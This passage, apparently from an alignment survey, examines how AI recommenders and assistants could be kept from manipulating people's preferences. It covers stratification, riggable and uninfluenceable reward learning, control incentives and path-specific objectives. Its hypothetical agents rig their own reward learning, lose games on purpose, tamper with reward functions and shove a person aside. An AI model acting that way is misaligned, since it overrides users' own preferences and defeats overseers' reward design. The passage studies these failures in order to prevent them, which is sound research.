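Stopping now and never having existed are different defaults for a system that has already been running. Suppose the developers used the naive score for a month and then switched to stratification. By then autoplay has converted the middle group, and switching it off doesn't restore their preference for the piano. If ∅ means doing nothing from tonight, 40% of people hold u under ∅. Autoplay then scores 6 and lessons 3, so the assistant keeps choosing autoplay, as the naive version did. If ∅ means that nobody ever built the assistant, 70% hold u and lessons score higher.

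But a world without this assistant may contain others. If people would have used a rival's product that also autoplays series, the middle group would hold v under ∅, and autoplay would again score 6. Two companies could each justify their own influence by pointing to the other's. A commenter raised this problem with a related definition of manipulation, which treated influence as undesirable only when it came from the AI itself. The same commenter noted that the counterfactual becomes undefined if humanity is extinct in it. Similarly, if a medical AI saves a patient's life, it can't use the preferences she would have had without it, because she would have died.

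Researchers studying recommenders need a default they can simulate. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses a recommender that picks items at random to approximate having no recommender. In the simulations, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning did 35% worse on the resulting measure than one that optimised only for the next click. That one did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for departing from the default. But a random feed still exposes users to things they would not have looked for. It also shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the two unpenalised recommenders.

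The default can also be an active policy. In *Stratified learning and action*, Armstrong suggests an "obsessive learning policy" that does nothing but study people's values. The AI would then act on the values it would have found if it had only been studying, so it would not have to trade off learning against acting. But studying people can change them. Kanwal and Tran describe eliciting a preference as itself an intervention in how the preference forms. Someone who has answered a thousand questions about the piano may feel differently about it than if nobody had asked.

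The result also depends on whom the learner would study. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues describe a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career is the one named by the parent the child would ask by default. Stratification prevents the child from choosing the more convenient parent, but whoever sets the default still has to choose one.

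### Harmful defaults

A default can be useful even if carrying it out would be harmful, because the AI doesn't have to carry it out. Armstrong's extreme example is a default of taking people apart to see what they prefer. If this process would clearly find that people object to it, the AI would leave them intact and try to deduce what the process would have found.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a milder example with a robot at a concert venue. At the door it hands out wristbands to guests it believes are adults, and later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It soon learns to give everyone a wristband. They fix this by rewarding each drink according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. Always asking is a poor policy, with an expected reward of −1, because the robot loses a point for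 bothering each guest and gains nothing on average at the bar. But it works as a default because an ID check gives wristbands only to adults. A robot that maximises the revised reward gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

Stratification works only if the default action leaves preferences unchanged, just as checking someone's ID doesn't change their age. A default that changes preferences would give the wrong answer even if nobody ever carried it out. If the default in the worked example were autoplay, only 40% of people would hold u under ∅, and the assistant would choose autoplay.

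Using the AI's inaction as the default can be harmful, as in the cases of addiction that Kanwal and Tran warn about. Someone who would have become addicted to gambling without the AI has a counterfactual preference for gambling, and a stratified AI would try to satisfy it.

The opposite problem arises in education. Suppose lessons led all the viewers in the worked example to love the piano. The naive score of lessons would rise from 4.5 to 6, but the stratified score would stay at 4.5, because without the lessons these people would have remained viewers. Kanwal and Tran propose a human tutor as the baseline for educational systems. If a tutor would have had the same effect, everyone would hold u under ∅, so lessons would score 6 and autoplay 0. But this default gives the right result only because the designers have already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable.

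### When the untouched world becomes remote

It is fairly clear what someone would have wanted without the assistant for a single evening, but over decades, the person they would have been without it has less and less in common with who they are. For example, a woman might take up the cello at thirty because her assistant suggests it. By fifty, she plays in an orchestra and most of her friends are musicians. Without the assistant, she would have gone into local politics and never touched an instrument. A stratified assistant would judge tonight's rehearsal by the preferences she would have had as a local politician.

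Small differences are enough to bring this about. Suppose everyone's actual preference matches their counterfactual one at first, and each year a tenth of the remaining matches are lost. After ten years, 35% of people's preferences would still match, and after twenty only 12%. The assistant's observations would also become less and less informative about the preferences it was serving, since they would all come from the lives people had actually led.

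The designers could update the default, so that each year ∅ means doing nothing from that point on. The counterfactual person would then diverge from the real one for at most a year. But each year's influence would become part of the next year's baseline. Suppose the assistant books lessons, as it would under stratification, but its interface turns five in every hundred people from pianists into viewers each year without anyone intending it. The share holding u would fall from 70% to 65%, then to 60% and 55%. In the third year, with the share at 55%, lessons would score 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.75 and autoplay 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so the assistant would start autoplaying series for everyone.

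## When an AI can steer what it learns about a person's preferences

An assistant that someone uses every day keeps learning what they want while acting on what it has learnt so far, so its actions affect what it learns next. Armstrong and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a child asking for career advice, developed a general theory of this kind of learning.

### From histories to reward functions

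Their agent takes an action, observes something, acts again, and stops after n turns. The record of everything it has done and seen is a history, h = a1 o1 a2 o2 … an on. A reward function R gives every complete history a number, so it does the job that u and v do in the worked example. A reward-learning process, written ρ, turns a complete history into a probability for each reward function:

P(R | h, ρ)

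The agent chooses the policy π that maximises the reward it expects from whichever function ρ selects:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

This definition is so broad that it includes procedures nobody would call learning. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for letting entitled users into the private part of a forum and checks whether they are entitled by asking for a password. The bot earns the most reward by telling users the password and then asking them for it.

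Some procedures that look sound have the same flaw. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the theory, an AI has to find out whether people want cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It must work out which guard is honest and, once it is sure, accept that guard's answer. Suppose "sure" means 99% confident, and the AI is 98% confident that the red guard is honest. It expects the red guard to say "cake", but it finds death easier to provide. One more piece of evidence would commit it to cake, so it has a reason to stop investigating. It could also use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

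### The child and its parents

In the career example, R_B rewards the child for becoming a banker and R_D for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child can expect a reward of 10 if it ends up with R_B and 1 if it ends up with R_D. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. The three versions of the example differ only in what the child believes about its parents before asking.

| The child's belief | If it asks its mother | If it asks its father | The process is |
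|---|---|---|---|
| She will say "banker" and he will say "doctor" | R_B | R_D | riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | R_B or R_D, 50% each | R_B or R_D, 50% each | unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | R_B or R_D, 50% each | R_B or R_D, 50% each | uninfluenceable |

The definition of "riggable" uses the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities:

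e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

A process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history h_m, the expected final average is the same under every policy:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) × e(h) does not depend on π

Otherwise the learning process is riggable. A child who knows that its parents will disagree can make the average equal R_B by asking its mother, or R_D by asking its father, so it can choose its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

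Christiano's argument about fixed preferences relied on the rule that the average of an agent's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, equals its present belief. An unriggable process obeys this rule for reward functions, whatever the agent does. Probability theory guarantees the rule for beliefs about facts that the agent can't change, but the designers of ρ have to make sure that ρ obeys it. Suppose the reward is R_H if a coin lying on a rock shows heads and R_T if it shows tails, and the AI starts at 50:50. If it looks at the coin, it will become certain of one function but can't predict which, and if it doesn't look, it stays at 50:50. The average is ½R_H + ½R_T in both cases. But if the AI can turn the coin over, it can make sure that the coin shows heads and the reward is R_H, which breaks the rule.

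An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition, which is that the reward function depends only on the environment. Here an environment, μ, is a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, assigning reward functions to environments, such that for every R and every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

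The agent's actions change what it learns about μ but not μ itself. If the parents agree, η assigns R_B to the world where both would say "banker" and R_D to the world where both would say "doctor". Asking either parent only tells the child which of these worlds it lives in.

If the parents answer independently, no such rule exists. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks its mother becomes certain of R_B without knowing what its father would have said, so η must assign R_B to that world. But a child who asks its father becomes certain of R_D, so η must also assign R_D to the same world.

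Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the agent's average belief about μ. The converse is false, as the example of the independent parents shows. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments can be enlarged, every unriggable process has an equivalent uninfluenceable one, with the same averages and therefore the same best behaviour. The equivalent process may look odd. For the independent parents, it can assign 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D to the world where both would say "banker", so that success as a doctor counts against the child.

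*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural equivalent, with two worlds in place of the four combinations of answers. In one world both parents would say "banker", and in the other both would say "doctor". A child who asks only once can't tell this version from the original, but the two differ when the child has extra information. Suppose the child overhears its mother say that she would recommend banking. If the parents answer independently, asking her is now worth 10 and asking the father is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the process, which was unriggable only because the child knew so little, has become riggable. In the two-world version, the father would also say "banker", so the child gains nothing by choosing between them.

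### Losing by every standard at once

An agent whose learning process can be rigged may accept an outcome that is certain to be worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but that asking the mother lowers the agent's score by 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Judged by R_B | Judged by R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
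| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both R_B and R_D. But the child will be judged by R_B if it asks its mother and by R_D if it asks its father, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks its mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. The reason is easiest to see with two reward functions. If one policy is certain to score higher than another on both functions, then each function has a threshold that the better policy always exceeds and the worse one never reaches. When the process is unriggable, each function gets the same average weight under both policies, so the weighted average of the two thresholds is also the same. The better policy's expected reward is above that average and the worse policy's is below it, so the agent won't choose the worse one.

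Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages, and subtracting a point for asking the mother is one example. Without that penalty, asking the mother was no worse than asking the father by either function, so the child sacrificed nothing even though its process was riggable. A riggable process may therefore cause no such sacrifice with its current reward functions, but a small change to them can be enough to cause one.

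### Why a fair coin is not enough

Unriggability rules out pushing the reward in a chosen direction, but it allows an agent to make the reward independent of the person's preferences. Armstrong's example is a robot that will either tidy or cook. Its owner hasn't decided which, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. It can wait for the decision, or flip a fair coin and adopt whichever task comes up. The expected reward is ½R_tidy + ½R_cook in both cases, so the process is unriggable.

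Suppose the right task is worth 10 if the robot starts now and 8 if it waits. The robot calculates that flipping the coin is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8, so it flips. But the coin picks the wrong task half the time, so if the wrong task is worth nothing to the owner, flipping is worth only 5 to them.

This could be made to look like learning by assuming that a hidden fact determines both the coin flip and the owner's decision, so that the coin reveals what the owner was going to say. A robot that either waits or flips never sees both results, so nothing it observes contradicts this assumption. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* rejects such a model because its counterfactuals are wrong, and counts the process as uninfluenceable only if the robot learns from the owner alone. The partial converse does not require correct counterfactuals, because it compares processes by what the agent can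 observe. The hidden fact plays the same role here as the two worlds in which the parents always agree.

An agent can even reverse its goal without rigging anything. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead, while still playing the side the coin picks. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory. But with the swap it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap and loses on purpose.

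### The counterfactual construction

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by asking what it would have concluded if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, here written π0. For each possible environment, the new rule is

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π0, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent applies it in three steps.

1. For each environment, work out which histories the default policy would have produced.
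2. Apply the original process ρ to those histories.
3. Weight the results by how probable each environment is, given what the agent has actually seen.

The agent's real actions enter only at the third step, as evidence. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an earlier version that uses the initial state of the world in place of μ. Their short proof is that the initial state was settled before the agent acted, and what the default policy would have led to from there doesn't depend on what the agent does instead.

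In the worked example, the environment is the person's response type. The naive score corresponds to a process that reads off whatever preference the person holds after the action. Its average is 0.7u + 0.3v after lessons and 0.4u + 0.6v after autoplay, so it is riggable. Now apply the construction with ∅ as the default. After autoplay, 40% of people still hold u, and they would certainly have held u under ∅. The other 60% hold v, and as the earlier calculation showed, half of them would have held u. The average is therefore

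0.4u + 0.6 × (0.5u + 0.5v) = 0.7u + 0.3v

which is the same as after lessons. Autoplay gives the assistant less information about each person than doing nothing would, but it no longer changes what the assistant expects to learn.

These are the stratified weights. Stratification is the special case in which ρ returns the preference W and the default is ∅. The general construction accepts any number of reward functions and can handle processes that end in uncertainty. It would stop the tidying robot from gaining from the coin, because only the owner's decision counts when the default is to wait.

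### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a simulated four-by-three grid. The agent starts with its father one square west, its mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. Until it has asked a parent, its reward is an equal mixture of the two functions. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

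The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. The 36 states were the combinations of twelve squares and three possible beliefs about the reward. The agents took random actions 10% of the time, and the researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setting. A standard agent used the process as described, while a counterfactual agent used the version with a default policy of walking east three times. That policy takes the agent to its mother, so her answer defined the correct reward.

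| Parents' answers | Type of process | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

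When the parents disagree, the counterfactual agent already knows what its mother would say and goes straight to the money. The standard agent walks to its mother first, because only hearing her answer can make R_B certain. This detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so it sacrifices reward with certainty.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, the money counts for 5 (half of 10), which is more than it could get as a doctor, so it takes the money and scores −0.1 by the correct function. When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer, and errs whenever its mother would have disagreed.

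The experiments show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find these exploits in a very small world. They aren't independent evidence that the counterfactual agent serves people better, because its default policy also defines the correct answer. If the father's answer were correct instead, the counterfactual agent would score 2.25 and the standard agent 5.2 when all four combinations were equally likely.

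### What the construction takes for granted

The agent needs a model of its environment to work out what the default policy would have led to, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it knows the true model. This assumption matters because whether a process counts as uninfluenceable depends on which environments the agent believes are possible. Suppose the assistant in the worked example wrongly believed that nobody's preferences ever change. Reading off people's preferences after autoplay would then count as uninfluenceable, since every reading would seem to reveal a fixed fact, even though the process is actually riggable. Developers who tested for rigging with the assistant's own model would not detect it.

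The designers also have to choose a default policy under which people form preferences worth serving. Such preferences may not exist for every question. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* distinguished narrow values, such as having a nice time now, from ambitious ones about the long-run future of the universe. Narrow values plausibly exist before the AI acts, but people may arrive at ambitious ones only after long reflection. A reply said that narrow values are similar across many counterfactual situations, while ambitious ones depend on the details. The construction will always produce an answer about the long-run future, but a slightly different default might produce a different answer. A second commenter disagreed that ambitious values come later, arguing that they are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs.

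Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to correct, but Armstrong and colleagues don't develop one.

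Even a process that meets every condition restricts only how the agent arrives at its reward function. The agent may still question people more forcefully than they would like, because it gains from learning sooner. The reward function may also be bad. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined a process that always selects the same function, which counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because no action can change which function it selects, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

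## Objectives that leave out effects passing through preferences

In a causal influence diagram, the incentive to drug the teacher appears as a path from the agent's action through the smiles to its utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use such paths as a general test for which variables an AI could benefit from influencing. The test suggests a way to protect people's preferences: leave every effect that passes through them out of the AI's objective.

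### Instrumental control incentives

An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its effect on that variable makes a difference to its utility. To check, take the AI's best action a* and compute its utility. Then compute it again, but give the variable the value it would have had after some other action d. For the preference W and the score S, the incentive exists if, for some d,

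E[S(a*, W(a*))] ≠ E[S(a*, W(d))]

Under the naive score, the best action in the worked example is autoplay, which scores 6. If the assistant autoplayed series but everyone kept the preference they would have had under ∅, it would score only 3, as it does under stratification. The difference of 3 points comes entirely from changed preferences, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on W. (If several policies are optimal, the inequality has to hold for all of them.)

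The definition covers incentives to preserve preferences as well as incentives to change them. Suppose autoplay were worth only 5 to viewers. Lessons would then be the best action, with a score of 4.5, but they would score only 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 if preferences changed as they do after autoplay. In this case the assistant would have an instrumental control incentive to keep pianists' preferences as they are.

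Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. In their recommender example, the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path, so the system could gain from showing polarising posts. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no post can change what someone thought before seeing it, so the diagram allows no such incentive on them.

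An older definition would have included them, because it required only that the AI would benefit from setting the variable, whether or not it could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way of doing so.

An incentive requires a path, whatever the equations are, but whether a path comes with an incentive depends on the equations. If u and v valued every kind of evening equally, the path through W would still be in the diagram, but the assistant would gain nothing by converting anyone. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet established how often a path comes with an incentive, and that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

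### Rewarding predicted clicks

The recommender's designers can't do much about the arrow from posts to opinions, but they can remove the arrow from opinions to utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The reward still depends on the posts, so the system has an incentive to show posts that the user likes, but it no longer gains anything by changing the user's opinions.

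A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of this design, gave an example of what the design can achieve. Suppose a site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as they don't click on one. They click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but if they do, the post makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the others. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2, so a recommender rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. If the recommender is instead rewarded for the original user's predicted clicks, every panda post has a predicted 40% chance of a click. Five panda posts are then predicted to get only 0.66 clicks, so the recommender shows cats.

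The prediction model must not include the effect of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest assuming that posts don't affect one another, or training the model on data in which each user saw only one post. The commenter replied that the assumption is false in practice and that one post per user leaves little data to learn from. Real systems also pool clicks from many users, which makes it harder to distinguish a person's opinions before they saw the posts from their opinions afterwards. In his thesis, Carey uses a slightly different reward, the clicks users would give if they had first seen posts that don't change their opinions, though nobody can observe those clicks directly.

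### Path-specific objectives

The same idea applies to an agent that acts many times. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part, written Z. A delicate state is one that designers find hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm. Preferences and political beliefs are typical examples. A state may also be delicate for legal reasons, as when a trading agent could profit by moving a market price but the law forbids doing so on purpose. A recommender's bandwidth costs, by contrast, are robust, because the designers know exactly how much they want to save.

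A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths, so designers can use one to leave out effects that pass through Z.

1. Choose a default action ā, and a policy π for everything the agent will do after its present action.
2. Delete every arrow through which the action could reach Z. This includes arrows from the robust state, because an assistant could also change someone's preference by having their piano taken away.
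3. Work out the value Z(ā) that the delicate state would have after the default action.
4. Score each possible action a by the total reward it would bring if the delicate state had the value Z(ā):

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā), π)]

This is a nested counterfactual, because it combines the effects of one action with a variable that takes its value from another. Both calculations use the same noise terms, so in the worked example they concern the same person. With ∅ as the default action and W as the delicate state, the scores are:

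| Response type | Share | Preference held fixed | Lessons | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds u under every action | 40% | u | 6 | 0 |
| Holds u unless autoplay intervenes | 30% | u | 6 | 0 |
| Holds v under every action | 30% | v | 1 | 10 |
| Average | | | 4.5 | 3 |

Doing nothing scores 2, so the path-specific effect is 2.5 for lessons and 1 for autoplay, and the assistant books lessons. It has no instrumental control incentive on W because the edited diagram has no path from its action to W.

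Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate Z(ā). The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designers can write a rule for how the state tends to change by itself, such as a certain share of pianists losing interest each year. They can also hold the state at a recorded value, which is simplest but ignores such changes. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive will return.

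### Where the scores part from stratification

The scores in the table are the same as the stratified ones because preferences in the worked example affect only the score. The two methods differ once preferences also affect what people do. Stratification uses the counterfactual preference to score what actually happens after the action, including anything people do because their preferences have changed. A path-specific objective treats the preference as an input to the reward and replaces it wherever it appears.

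Suppose the converted pianists sell their pianos, a loss of 5 as measured by u. Stratification includes this loss, so the score of autoplay falls to 0.3 × (−5) + 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. The path-specific score stays at 3, because in the edited model these people are still pianists and don't sell anything. If autoplay were worth 18 to viewers instead of 10, the path-specific score would be 5.4 and the stratified score 3.9. An assistant using the path-specific score would then autoplay series, while one using the stratified score would book lessons.

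Stratification gives the better result here because the assistant still has an instrumental control incentive on people's actual preferences. But the same incentive could make the assistant convert people if something viewers do happened to be good by the standard of u.

Stratification can score a whole strategy, while a path-specific objective scores one action at a time and takes later actions from the policy π. Under such an objective, asking the user a question has no value if π ignores the answer. Incentives can also depend on other decisions. In an example from Carey, an agent must enter 9 twice to open a lock. It has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit only if the first was right, because after an 8, the second digit makes no difference.

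Because the agent decides afresh each time, it also adapts to changes it didn't try to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed expects no points from the short way, so it takes the long one. But if it occasionally acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way.

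This agent earns 1.43 points on average when it acts randomly 10% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also scored the agents with a hidden penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent had been given. With that penalty, the agent with random actions gets 0.9 and the ordinary agent gets −1. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, because once the person is in the river, avoiding the short way would not get them out. It is more questionable for preferences. An assistant that had accidentally turned someone into a viewer would then autoplay series for them, whereas a stratified assistant whose default was that it had never existed would keep booking lessons.

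### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent may also be able to alter the program that computes its reward. Farquhar and colleagues treat this program as another delicate state, because even a well-written reward function can't penalize tampering once the agent has replaced it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore includes a design in which the agent evaluates every plan with its current reward function. The agent can predict that a plan will change the function, but it doesn't use the new function to evaluate the result.

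An assistant that uses a person's present preference as its reward function behaves much like one that has a path-specific objective with a fixed state. Tonight, autoplay again scores 3 and lessons score 4.5. The next evening, the assistant judges its plans by the preference each person has then.

That creates a new incentive if the assistant plans ahead. Suppose a friend may interest a pianist in series tonight. If this happens, the assistant will autoplay series tomorrow, which is worth 0 to u, instead of booking a lesson worth 6. Judged by tonight's preference, the assistant gains 6 points by keeping the friend away. The path runs from its action to tomorrow's preference, from there to tomorrow's action, and then to tonight's score. To remove this path, the designers have to make the assistant plan as if its later actions would not respond to the change. (An objective that keeps the first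 reward function permanently would avoid the conflict between evenings, but the assistant would then ignore everything the person came to want later.)

Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to deal with agents that corrupt the feedback they learn from. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, drawn separately from the same policy. For example, the assistant might autoplay series tonight and ask the person to rate a piano lesson. If watching the series has made the person rate series more highly, the assistant doesn't credit tonight's choice with the higher rating. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective whose default policy is the agent's own.

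### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on preferences using a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws users in proportion to their loyalty, and the recommender, a small neural network, chooses an article for each. A user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type of article, and each click earns the recommender 1 point.

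In the simulation, clicks make users more loyal, so they come back more often. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they see, whether or not they click. The simulation ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps it replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. A recommender can therefore spread by attracting predictable users and making them even more predictable.

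Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because a service may properly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy, so that it used interests the recommender had not influenced. One version kept the users' starting interests. Another simulated how interests would have developed if the articles had been random, and a third assumed that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

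Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the change in users' interests compared with the ordinary score, and the one based on random articles did slightly better than the others. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as with the ordinary score, loyalty changed just as much, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy moves recommenders between groups of users so that they aren't rewarded for changes they have caused. It slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change by the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

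Users' interests changed under all three versions. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted them, because the simulated users always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shifts them faster because it keeps showing users the same things. The experiment supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces influence, but it was a simulation whose designers wrote the equation for influence and could compute the interests that users would otherwise have had.

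### Influence without an incentive

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single harmful accident can show that it is not.

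Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to attempts to influence them in many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions and could have done so even if the platform gained nothing from the shift. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a user for whom the most interesting content is radicalising. A recommender whose only objective is to interest this user will still radicalise them.

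Carey's thesis calls this kind of influence an impact incentive. An AI has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than some threshold away from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test is weaker than the one for instrumental control. The variable and the utility must both lie downstream of the decision, but the variable need not lie on a path from the decision to the utility. Opinions in the redesigned recommender pass this test, since posts still affect them. The concept also appears in the title of the June 2025 revision of Carey and colleagues' paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

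Stratification allows the same kind of influence in the worked example. If autoplay is worth 20 to viewers, both methods score it at 6 and lessons at 4.5. The assistant therefore chooses autoplay and converts the middle group, although converting them adds nothing to the score.

The designers could subtract a penalty for the distance between people's actual preferences and the baseline. A penalty of more than 5 points per converted person would be enough here, because autoplay wins by 1.5, which is 0.3 × 5. Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far an AI may move people's expected preferences has a similar purpose. But the penalty makes the AI's objective depend on actual preferences again. Carey points out that this restores the instrumental control incentive. The AI would now try to keep people close to the baseline.

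He thinks a path-specific objective suits designers who object only to deliberate manipulation and are happy for users to discover new interests. A penalty, in his view, suits designers who know what the state should be and want the AI to defend it, for example against political content creators who are trying to radicalise users.

### When another variable gives the preference away

Armstrong and Gorman argue that there is a more basic problem than side effects, because an AI may still behave as if it were manipulating people after its designers have removed the incentive. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game that earns money when they buy weapons. A new player who loses to an expert with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon made the difference and buy one. To discourage the AI from arranging such losses, the designers reward it for the purchases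 it predicts from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is no better. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, but only the flashy one changes their ranking. The AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match if the original ranking is restored.

If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, a player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces but also learns how to use one. The AI has to predict what a player would buy if they had learnt to use a mace without coming to overrate maces. Its data include no such player, and they fit two explanations equally well: players buy maces because they overrate them, or because they know how to use them. If the AI adopts the second explanation, restoring the original ranking makes no difference to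 its predictions, and it keeps matching new players with mace-wielding experts.

More data may not fully solve this problem. If the AI encounters a player with the missing combination, that player may be unusual, such as an artist who ignores the ranking and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

The same thing could happen in the worked example. Suppose that after autoplay, everyone who prefers series knows the characters and plots, and nobody else does. An assistant that attributes viewers' enjoyment to this knowledge will predict that the middle group would enjoy series even if they still held u. The path-specific score of autoplay then rises from 3 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6, which is the naive score.

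One of the criticised paper's authors replied that the absence of a control incentive on a variable had never meant that the variable was safe from side effects. The concept was supposed to identify an agent's instrumental goals, and the group had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clear. The response was that the danger is greater than ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to act as though it were targeting the variable. The author agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there".

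The theorem about paths is correct, and the mace doesn't refute it. But the theorem applies to an agent that can compute the counterfactual, and Armstrong and Gorman show that an agent learning from ordinary data may compute something else. Carey and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy.

Another commenter suggested holding the player's knowledge of the game fixed as well. That would block this route, but if designers kept holding more things fixed, they would gradually remove the AI's ability to earn money from its choice of opponents. The commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

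Redrawing the diagram can also make an incentive disappear without changing the AI. Carey describes an example from Christiano in which a Q-learning agent chooses an action that affects the next state and, through it, the reward. If the diagram shows the agent maximising the reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But the diagram can equally show the agent maximising its current estimate of the reward, which it calculates from the present state and the action. No path to the utility then passes through the next state, although the program and its behaviour are the same. A diagram can hide an incentive in the same way when a recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks. If the prediction model has learnt that users who see one panda post then click on all the others, the recommender will show pandas, even though its diagram has no path through the user's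 opinions.

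## Whether counterfactual preferences can be estimated from data

Stratification, counterfactual reward learning and path-specific objectives all depend on what a person would have wanted under the default policy. The worked example gave this information in its table of response types, but real developers have no such table. They can find out what someone prefers after a month with autoplay or after the same month without it, but not both.

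Trying the two in turn doesn't solve the problem, because autoplay's influence may last beyond the month, as the influence of X's algorithm seemed to last, and people's tastes may drift in the meantime.

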